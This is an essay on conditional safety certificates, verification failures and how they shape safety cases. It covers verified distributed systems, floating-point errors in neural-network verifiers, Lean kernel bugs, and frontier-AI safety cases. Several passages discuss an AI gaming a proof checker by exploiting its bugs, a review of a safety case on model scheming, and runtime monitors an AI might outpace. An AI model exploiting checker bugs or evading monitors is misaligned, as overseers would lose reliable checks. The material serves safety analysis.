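Research on safe exploration has shown four ways a certificate can fail. A premise may be false, for example if the user sets the norm bound too low. Someone may replace a quantity in the proof with a more convenient one, as implementers did when they set β to 2. A premise may be impossible to test without risking an accident. And the certificate may be so cautious that users loosen it to get anything done.

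Engineers and mathematicians have certified systems much larger than a drone's controller, including servers, image classifiers and the programs that check proofs. Researchers have searched several of these systems for errors, and false premises and convenient replacements are common in them. In the cases below, nobody had to risk an accident to test a premise, and there is only indirect evidence that excessive caution led anyone to loosen a proof.

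### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

A distributed system runs on several computers and must keep their data consistent even if messages get lost or a computer crashes. Developers often get such programs wrong, so some research groups have written them together with machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of these programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each between 20,000 and 54,000 lines long. The researchers read the code and ran it while duplicating messages and making disk operations fail.

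They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi cut off its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | One tool reported success although the prover had crashed |
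| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules the servers use to agree on their data, and they are hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the verified systems for more than eight months and found none (last row). One year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12. They warn against comparing the total bug counts, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs prevented them.

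Many of the other bugs come from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithm was proved correct for a network that never loses or duplicates messages, but its servers communicated by a method that allows both. A duplicated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one, and a lost message could keep an update from ever reaching the users of another server.

Verdi also depended on an assumption that nobody had written down. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another crashed while listing the requests the first had missed. The function that made the list came from verified code, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need. A SafeOpt user can see that the norm bound is an assumption, but the developers of a program as large as Verdi may not know everything their proof assumes.

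The bugs in IronFleet's tools show how small errors can combine. The package contained incompatible libraries, which made the prover crash. Another tool treated the crash as a success, so it would have passed any program, including one that asserted something false.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues say their results should be generalized with care, but newer cases fit the pattern. Kiran Gopinathan's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) examines a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The library had two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in a part without a specification, and the other was in the runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of other programs, and reviews found real defects in the specifications,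 including some in published standards.

### Testing these premises harms nobody

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a set of automatic tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests run the unverified code with duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and artificial error reports. They also deliberately break the verified program to check whether the verifier detects the fault. In IronFleet, a change to seven lines switched off the protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification.

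None of this endangers anyone's data, because developers can run a copy of the server on a spare computer. Researchers can also look for counterexamples in image classifiers and proof checkers without causing harm. The drone is different because the flight that reveals a hidden dip in its score also crashes it. The same difficulty probably arises wherever a certificate covers a physical machine, or a live service that nobody can copy faithfully.

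The relevant code in the three systems was typically a few hundred lines long, yet its developers had missed bugs that a fairly simple, safe test could find. A completed proof may make running such tests seem less urgent.

### A proof about exact numbers

An image classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. Its answer is robust if every image within a distance ε of the original gets the same label. One way to certify this is to apply a version of SafeOpt's slope rule. Let m be the winning label's lead in score over a rival, and L the steepest rate at which that lead can change. If m > L · ε for every rival, every image within ε gets the same label. For example, if m = 3, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 2.4, so that rival cannot overtake the winning label.

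The certifier calculates an upper limit on this L from the network's weights instead of assuming one, which removes the premise that was hardest to defend in safe exploration. But the calculation assumes the network computes with exact numbers, and computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 plus 1 is 100,000,000. The proof therefore covers a slightly different function from the one the computer runs, much as SafeOpt's theorem used a formula for β while the drone flew with β = 2.

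Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find false certificates from two neural-network verifiers that leave no slack in their estimates of robustness. The slope rule leaves slack because L · ε usually overstates how much the lead can shrink. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether this slack can absorb the rounding errors.

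For ordinary networks, certificates are nearly always reliable at the distances that matter. Murray tested three image classifiers with a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. False certificates existed for all three, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search of the certified test images found no false certificates.

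Murray then changed the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the network stayed almost the same in exact arithmetic. The handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but for 24 of these the search now found a nearby image that the network labeled differently. For the other two classifiers, the search refuted 204 certificates (2.5 percent) and 370 (7.9 percent). The true counts may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it does not check rounding.

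Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on how a computer carries out the arithmetic. One was right on 98.11 percent of test images at one numerical precision and on 0.11 percent at another. They tested eight verifiers on four kinds of network, and every verifier failed on at least two of the four. One of the two networks that every verifier failed on never misbehaved on any computer setup they tried, which makes the result somewhat less alarming. But they see no easy repair, and they expect that a verifier that is sound in practice will need strong assumptions about the computer. Those assumptions would be further premises of the certificate.

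### What it costs to allow for rounding

A verifier can add an allowance for rounding, as SafeOpt does for noise. Murray compared a new certifier that includes this allowance with GPUPoly, an existing verifier. The figures are the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Test images | GPUPoly, ignoring rounding | GPUPoly, allowing for it | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, allowing for it |
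|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| Characters (EMNIST-ByClass) | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| Characters (EMNIST-Balanced) | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

The two tools allow for different kinds of change to an image, so comparisons within each tool are more useful than comparisons between them. On four of the five networks, GPUPoly certifies almost nothing when it accounts for rounding. Its user is then tempted to ignore rounding, which brings the certificates back, just as a SafeOpt user whose search cannot start is tempted to ignore the problem.

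Most neural-network verifiers ignore rounding error. Murray lists many that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, but doesn't document why. Their developers may have found it impractical to allow for the error, or they may have been working on other problems. Fonseca and colleagues describe no case in which someone weakened a proof because it was too cautious.

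The last column shows that much of the caution was avoidable. Murray adds a single allowance to the final lead, while GPUPoly adds one to each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Neither tool loses any certificates if the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic. Similarly, the newer formula for β made SafeOpt's band far narrower without weakening the theorem.

A proof assistant has checked the theory behind Murray's certifier, but the certificates come from a separate Python program that, as Murray acknowledges, nobody has verified.

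### Where the risk goes once a proof exists

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, identify four places the risk moves to when someone proves a system safe: the verifier may accept something that isn't a proof, the underlying theory may be inconsistent, the formal definitions may not express what people mean by safety, or the model in the proof may not match the deployed system. The proof depends on the verifier, theory, definitions and model all being right, but it doesn't show that they are.

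Of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems, three were in the verifier's tools, two were in the definitions, and eleven were mismatches between the model and the system. Rounding is also a mismatch of this kind, and so is a norm bound that is too low, because the model then excludes the real score function. For the travel contract in the previous section, the definitions correspond to adequacy, and the match between model and system corresponds to fidelity.

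None of the failures here came from an inconsistent theory. Kang and Kim explain why a safety proof needs its theory only to be consistent. Suppose a theory proves that no input ever makes a program misbehave, but some input does. Running the program on that input produces a record that can be turned into a proof of misbehaviour. The theory would then prove both a statement and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

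Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the premise that the logic is consistent always remains. Several of the certificates in the previous section use the proof assistant Lean. *Lean4Lean* cites a proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, with added axioms about very large sets, is consistent. This is a good premise to depend on, because every proof in the same theory shares it and logicians have studied such theories for about a century.

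The verifier has a worse record. Lean's kernel checks each finished proof. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug, an error that lets a false statement pass, in the Lean 3 kernel. The developers of Lean 4 then introduced some when they extended the kernel to make it faster.

In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated 22 July, describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, but the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe a second bug that did. Ramana Kumar had used the second bug in an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted the disproof. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness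 bug #14576* (2026) records that Kumar produced it with AI assistance, and that the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five soundness bugs, including those two. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on 21 August, fixed three more, bringing the total to eight in a month. The notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credit Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with finding these three using the company's internal models. All three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone who checks proofs from untrusted sources but not to a mathematician who checks only their own work.

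One of the three came from a convenient replacement for the kernel's equality test. The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition, and the test misses some equalities. To save time, the kernel stored the pairs it had found equal. If it had stored A as equal to B and B as equal to C, it treated A and C as equal without running the test, even where the test would not have found them equal. Its results then depended on the order of earlier checks, and a carefully built input could use this to prove a falsehood.

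Ciliberto and colleagues would guard against such bugs by requiring several independent checkers to agree. The Lean cases show that this helps but can fail. The independent checker nanoda caught the proofs that exploited the stored equalities, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the three bugs. Lean's developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, does not have that bug. Kumar had also shown in July that a single false proof could exploit a bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

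*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports a similar experience with two checkers for each type of file. Errors that would have gone unnoticed showed up as disagreements between the checkers. But the checkers' errors were not independent, and a mistake in a shared specification can make both wrong.

Kang and Kim point out that different proofs can share a verifier, a theory and a set of definitions, so examining them once helps with many proofs. The match with the deployed system has to be checked separately for each system. This is also where the study of distributed systems found the most bugs, although three prototypes are too few to generalize from.

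### How far a guarantee falls

Complexity theory, which studies how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem, has long relied on conditional theorems. Two of its standard problems are 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, which is to find the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network. The known algorithms took about n² and n³ steps, respectively, and theorists assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. They used these two hypotheses to prove that many other problems were hard as well.

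*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Every theorem that depended on either hypothesis lost its premise, but someone who had relied on 3SUM being slow in practice would hardly notice. For a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by about 1 percent, even if the new algorithm has no overhead. The input would have to contain about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the number of steps to halve.

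The theorems also keep much of their content. Their proofs are reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another and remain valid whether the problems are hard or easy. For example, all-pairs shortest paths and a certain kind of matrix product take the same time up to a constant factor. If theorists now assume only that the first needs at least n^2.9 steps, the same argument gives n^2.9 for the second. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also use existing reductions to obtain faster algorithms for many problems that theorists had considered hard. Theorems that rest on other hypotheses, such as one about the difficulty of satisfying logical formulas, are unaffected.

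In the drone example, the true norm exceeded the asserted bound by about 4 percent, and the score had a hidden dip just below the threshold. Here too, a small error in the bound leads to a small shortfall in the score, but the consequences may not be small. If the threshold marks the point where the controller becomes unstable, the drone crashes on that flight.

A user who doubts a premise can therefore ask how much the guaranteed quantity changes if the premise is slightly false, and what happens just past the threshold. For the complexity hypotheses, both answers are reassuring so far. This is partly luck, since the refutation does not rule out a much faster algorithm. For SafeOpt, a margin above the threshold would slow the search. It would protect against small errors in the norm bound B, but not against a bound that is four times too low.

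### When something searches for the gap

Physics determines how a drone responds to its controller gains, regardless of where the safety proof is weak. If the response dips at some gains, the search may never try them. This is one reason false assumptions so often do no harm in safe exploration.

In Murray's experiments, the search refuted no certificates at the usual distances with ordinary weights, but it refuted up to 7.9 percent with weights chosen to exploit rounding. Similarly, in simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, a norm bound that was too low caused far more unsafe runs on the worst function than on average. Any of the functions they tested might arise naturally, but an attacker who could choose one would choose the worst. A clean record under ordinary conditions is therefore some evidence that a drone is safe, but much weaker evidence that a system under attack is safe.

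An optimizer can cause the same problem without hostile intent. If developers reward an AI for proofs that a checker accepts, a false proof that exploits a bug in the checker gets the same reward as a valid one. A more capable AI is more likely to find such a proof, so a certificate that was reliable with one model may not be reliable with a more capable one.

The complexity hypotheses also show the limits of a long record of failed attempts, which is evidence about what the people searching could find with the methods they had. Theorists had tried for decades to beat the known exponents, and many regarded one of the central problems, finding triangles in sparse networks, as among the most reliably hard in the field. Then Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm that refuted the hypotheses.

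Defenders can search too, and their searches led to the Lean bugs being found and fixed. If all the premises are true, a search finds nothing, so SafeOpt's theorem and the travel contract's guarantee then hold even against an adversary.

Many premises about general AI systems are also difficult because they concern concepts with no measured scale. A norm can exceed its bound by a few percent, and Murray can calculate how far rounding may shift a score, so an engineer can estimate these errors and leave a margin for them. There is no such figure for how far a formal definition departs from what people mean by "harm". Kang and Kim hold that no proof can settle whether the definition captures that meaning, because people have to read it and judge.

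Experts can disagree even about terms much narrower than "harm". When Fonseca and colleagues reported that IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a request twice, the developers replied that this was not a bug. The specification required "linearizability", a standard consistency property, and they understood the term not to include carrying out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to say so. An engineer who doubts a norm bound can raise it by 20 percent and see how the extra caution affects performance. But nobody knows what it would mean to widen a definition of harm by 20 percent, or whether the wider definition would include the case that the first one missed.

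## How much confidence can a safety case draw from a conditional certificate?

A certificate gives the chance of harm if its premises are true. An engineer deciding whether to let the drone fly needs the overall chance of harm, including cases where a premise is false.

### Adding doubt about the premises

Let p be the probability that all the premises hold, and let q be the chance of an unsafe trial if at least one of them is false. Then

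chance of an unsafe trial ≤ δ · p + q · (1 − p).

Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure of the norm bound, has no doubt about the other premises, and chose δ = 1 percent. If q is the 13.4 percent that Fiedler and colleagues found on their worst function with a norm bound four times too low, the first term is 0.9 percent and the second is about 1.3 percent. The total is about 2.2 percent, more than double the certificate's 1 percent.

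A stricter δ mainly reduces the first term. If the engineer demands a δ of one in a million, the total is still about 1.3 percent. (The stricter δ also widens the band, raising β from 9.5 to 10.7 in the first section's example, which would lower q a little.) Better evidence for the norm bound reduces the second term. An engineer who is 99 percent sure of the bound gets a total of 1.1 percent with the original δ and 0.13 percent with the stricter one.

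The sum combines two kinds of probability. δ refers to repeated tuning runs with fresh measurement noise, while the 90 percent is a degree of belief in a fact about one machine. If the norm bound is true, at most 1 percent of runs on this drone are unsafe. If it is false, the rate may be 13.4 percent, however often the engineer repeats the procedure. The 2.2 percent figure is therefore sensible for deciding about the next run, but repeated runs on this drone would not show it as a failure rate.

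The 90 percent should also depend on how the user chose B. A user who lowered B until the search began to move has less reason to trust it than one who chose the same value beforehand.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that scientific estimates of catastrophic risks should account for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

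They apply this to a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of a flaw somewhere is 0.3 percent. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw. The argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The two researchers' corrected estimate was lower than the original, so this flaw had not concealed a danger.

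Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's calculations, its model and its underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. A machine-checked proof removes most of the doubt about calculations, but it can't rule out errors in the model, such as a false norm bound.

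Doubt raises the estimate only if q is larger than δ. Across all 100 functions in the simulations, an average of 0.86 percent of runs with the low norm bound were unsafe, below the δ of 1 percent. An engineer who regarded the drone as typical of those functions would estimate a total risk of about 1 percent, with or without full trust in B. If δ were one in a million instead, almost any doubt about a premise would account for most of the estimate.

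### Five premises at once

SafeOpt has five premises. If an engineer is 95 percent sure of each, their chances of being false add up to 25 percent, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75 percent. If the premises are independent, that chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. It could be as high as 95 percent if they always fail together. To guarantee 95 percent confidence in all five, however they are related, the engineer would have to be 99 percent sure of each.

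With a joint trust of 75 percent and q = 13.4 percent, the total is 4.1 percent. But the simulations measured q only for a false norm bound, and other premises can be more dangerous when they fail. If the only seed setting is unsafe, the first trial is almost certainly unsafe, so a 5 percent chance that the seed is unsafe adds nearly 5 percentage points to the total. The seed is one of the easiest premises to check, though.

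### Can anyone put a number on trust?

Nobody has recorded how often engineers' norm bounds have turned out to be valid, so the 90 percent figure looks invented. Someone who wants to fly the drone can also choose whatever figure makes the total acceptable.

But engineers cannot avoid such judgements by leaving the number out. Anyone who quotes the certificate's 99 percent as the drone's safety is in effect assuming that its premises are certain to hold. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from "the inevitability of uncertainty" and expect safety arguments to keep relying on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues similarly about AI risk. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing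 nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

They can at least work with ranges. The figures below give the total for δ = 1 percent. The last column shows the worst case, in which a false premise always leads to an unsafe trial.

| Trust in the norm bound | q = 0.86% (average function) | q = 13.4% (worst function) | q = 100% (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
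| 80% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

If the drone is cheap and its owner accepts a 5 percent risk, it makes no difference whether the trust is 80 or 90 percent, provided q is at most 13.4 percent. The engineer should therefore work on estimating q, for example by running the search on a simulated drone with norm bounds set too low on purpose.

A rough estimate can also be enough to reject a plan. Suppose the risk must stay below 0.1 percent. Even with δ = 0 and q = 13.4 percent, the engineer would need to be about 99.3 percent sure of the norm bound. An engineer who can't say whether their confidence is 80 or 90 percent may still know that it is below 99.3 percent.

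Another option is to count doubts instead of estimating them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, which gives the number of doubts resolved and the number identified. An engineer who had settled every SafeOpt premise except the norm bound would write 4|5. This requires no invented percentages, but it gives every doubt the same weight, and here the unresolved doubt is the most serious.

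### The certificate as one step in a longer argument

Engineers in several industries present such reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The report divides its main claim into smaller and smaller claims until each has its own evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step between claims.

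The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A good safety case begins during design and continues until the system goes out of service. The opposite is "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Some risk always remains, and the risk owner, a named person or organization, has to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

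A conditional certificate provides one step in this argument, from the premises to the conclusion that no tried setting scores below the threshold. Each premise becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. For the drone, the main claim could be that tuning will not damage it. The argument would need the following claims to support that.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
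| A score above the threshold means that the drone stays in the air | Flights and simulations with good and bad gains | The score covers only the first five seconds |
| The seed gains are safe | Repeated flights | A worn motor may change the result |
| The noise averages zero and stays within its limit | Spread of repeated scores | The noise may be larger at other gains |
| The score function belongs to the kernel's RKHS | Choice of a rough kernel | The length-scale may be too long |
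| Its norm is at most B | A simulator and a safety factor | The real drone may be rougher |
| It is nowhere steeper than L | The same simulator | The same difference between simulator and drone |
| The program uses the β from the theorem | Inspection and tests of the code | Undiscovered bugs |

The safety case needs the first and last claims, even though they are not premises of the theorem. The original drone experiment used β = 2, so a safety case for it would have had to rely on the cautious length-scale and experience with similar flights instead of the theorem.

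Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for AI safety cases because it gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A proof fills such a gap better than any other kind of argument, because reviewers can spend their time on the premises instead of debating whether the conclusion follows.

### What happens in safety cases for frontier AI

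Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models contain few theorems so far, but they depend on premises in the same way. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated the confidence in part of a case about cyberattacks. That part claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down.

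The argument has seven components, made up of three main claims and four supporting claims about the evidence and the reasoning. For an overall confidence of 95 percent, each component needs about 99.3 percent. If the confidence in the three main claims is 60, 90 and 80 percent, the overall confidence is about 20 percent, assuming all the components are independent. The cautious rule, which adds up the doubts, gives a guaranteed minimum of zero. The same two rules gave 77 and 75 percent for SafeOpt.

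Barrett and colleagues point out that under both rules, each extra claim lowers the result unless the claim is certain, so a careful argument that spells out its assumptions gets a lower figure than a vague one. The vague argument usually contains the same doubts without listing them, so comparing the two figures would be misleading. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced the framework that the calculation follows, and the framework's developers recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

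A safety case can depend heavily on a single premise. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model lacked at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found little support for the premise that a scheming AI would need both.

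The reviewers looked for cases in which people caused severe harm under ordinary supervision without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost at least 2 billion dollars in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes, though this is below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but they still count against the premise. If ordinary checks let a disastrous update through by mistake, an AI could submit a similar one on purpose without exceptional stealth.

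If the premise is false, the model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous. The tests would then be like a correct calculation with a false norm bound. The reviewers also judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in actual use. They gave no percentages, because such figures would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped, but their most important finding didn't need any. Reaching that finding took six people one day a week for three months, with little contact with the developer.

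Other published safety documents also leave open how much confidence is justified. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's framework acknowledges that its safety cases require many assumptions but doesn't specify them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) invites companies that consider the risk of catastrophe acceptably low to publish their numerical risk estimates, and predicts that these would be poorly justified.

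*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a numerical target of 1 in 10,000. Its list of defeaters includes the fact that nobody derived this target or assessed the confidence in it. The target is very demanding. Even if a false premise led to harm in only one of a hundred cases, and everything else were perfect, the developer would need to be 99 percent sure of that premise to meet it.

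### When does a second argument help?

A developer who cannot be that sure of one argument can look for another that supports the same claim on different grounds. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They expect any tiny black hole it might produce to evaporate at once. If that theory is wrong, the survival of certain dense stars is still evidence against the danger, because cosmic rays should have produced such black holes there too, and dangerous ones would have destroyed the stars long ago. Ord and colleagues regard the combined argument as significantly stronger than its parts.

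Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second argument adds to confidence. In their example, the claim is that safety software fails less than once in a thousand uses. One argument relies on thousands of tests without a failure, and the other on a proof that the program meets its specification. The tests need a reliable oracle, which judges whether each output is right, and the proof needs a correct specification. To be cautious, they assumed that a wrong oracle would never report a failure and that any program would pass verification against a wrong specification.

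In one example, each argument alone leaves a doubt of 12 percent, and the two together leave 4.5 percent. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4 percent.

The result depends heavily on whether the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together. In another example, the tests and the proof both succeed, but the specification has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, the final doubt is 0.022 percent. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong, for instance because the same people misunderstood what the software should do, the final doubt is 9.8 percent.

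A second piece of favorable evidence can reduce confidence. In one example, 10,006 clean tests give a confidence of 99.96 percent, and adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7 percent. The software was initially very unlikely to be free of faults, so it should have failed verification against a correct specification. Its passing suggests that the specification is wrong. A wrong specification here usually means that the test oracle is wrong too, so the clean tests are weaker evidence. Littlewood and Wright found this case by a numerical search and do not settle whether real experts hold such beliefs.

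One could build a second argument into safe exploration as well. Suppose an algorithm tries a setting only if two rules certify it: one from the SafeOpt variant that relies on the norm bound B, and one from LoSBO, which relies on the slope limit L. If the noise limits and the seed set are right, the search keeps its guarantee as long as either B or L is valid. An engineer who is 90 percent sure of each can be 99 percent sure that at least one is valid, provided the two are independent. With δ = 1 percent and q = 13.4 percent, the total falls from 2.2 to 1.1 percent.

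Requiring both rules to agree slows the search. The gain in confidence disappears if B and L come from the same simulator and it leaves out a loose joint that makes the real drone's behavior rougher. Both premises can then be false together, and the doubt stays near 10 percent. The engineer could gain more confidence by taking L from physical reasoning about the motors and B from measurements on other drones of the same model.

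### Checking premises on the spot

Some premises are uncertain during design but easy to check when they matter. A car's designer can't know whether the road will be icy, but the car may be able to detect ice. In *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems*, Schneider and Trapp (2013) apply such checks to machines that connect to one another during operation. They call their certificates ConSerts, short for conditional safety certificates. *ConSerts*, a description by Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute that developed them, explains that nobody can fully predict such combinations in advance, so it is virtually impossible to finalize a safety case during development.

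With ConSerts, engineers certify each machine beforehand, and the certificate states what the machine guarantees and what it demands from its partners and surroundings. During operation, the machines check whether one's guarantees meet the other's demands. Schneider and colleagues note that conditions may change from one moment to the next, for example when a sensor fails or when a partner's abilities or the road friction change.

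The rule for following distance could take this form. At 108 km/h, the certificate could guarantee that the car won't hit the one in front from a gap of 83 metres if it can brake at 4 m/s², and from a gap of 207 metres if it can brake at only 2 m/s². The car would measure the road's grip and choose the guarantee whose condition holds. The engineer would then have to trust that the sensor will detect ice in time, rather than that the road is dry.

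A norm bound is much less suitable for such a check, because measurements can refute it but never confirm it.

### Switching to a backup

A system needs a safe fallback for when the assumption behind its certificate fails. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a widely used design called the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simpler, carefully built one serves as a backup. Engineers define a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the backup can always keep the system safe. A monitor has to switch to the backup before the system leaves the recovery region.

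Suppose a test car must stay within 2 metres of its path. A faulty steering controller can let it drift sideways at up to 1 metre per second, the monitor needs 0.3 seconds to react, and the backup controller needs another 0.5 metres to stop the drift. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup by the time the car is 1.2 metres off its path. If the car drifts at 3 metres per second instead, it travels 0.9 metres before the monitor reacts and is already outside the limit when the backup takes over. The monitor thus depends on its own slope limit, a bound on how fast the situation can get worse. Engineers can support this limit with physics and tests, which is an advantage over a norm bound, but they still have to assert it.

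On the drone, a monitor could detect growing oscillations and switch back to the seed gains. If the monitor prevented nine out of ten crashes after an unsafe choice of gains, it would reduce the chance of a crash from 2.2 percent to about 0.2 percent. But the monitor would have to achieve that rate in exactly the cases where something unexpected had happened. A loose joint that makes the norm bound false may also keep the seed gains from steadying the drone. And if some gains flip the drone over before the sensors register anything unusual, the monitor cannot help.

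*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought about the backup. One requires engineers to verify the backup and the switch thoroughly in advance. The other does not assume the backup is safe, and checks its plans during operation so that the system can return at any time to the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But to check a plan, the system has to predict where it leads, which requires a valid model of how the aircraft move.

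Monitoring is harder when nobody knows what the failure will look like. Developers make the seven-day claim about cyberattacks because they cannot test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so they plan to detect them after release. Barrett and colleagues observe that not knowing the kind of attack also makes it hard to be confident in the monitoring or to estimate the harm if it fails. Even if everything works, the attack can continue for a week. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists a related defeater as unresolved, that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the safety case depends less on foreseeing each kind of attack.

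## What do critics and defenders of provable AI safety disagree about?

Defenders and critics of provable AI safety disagree about whether anyone can write accurate enough models of the dangers that make advanced AI worrying, and whether trying to do so is the best use of scarce effort. Both sides accept that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and both want more formal verification of software.

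### Proofs about symbols, harm in the world

Critics' most basic objection is that a proof about symbols does not establish that a system will be safe in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified that bugs in its onboard software would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Software faults account for roughly a fifth of the risk on Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

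Critics expect this gap to be much wider for dangers from AI. They argue that proving a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone would require a model of the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need measurements of the body's initial state.
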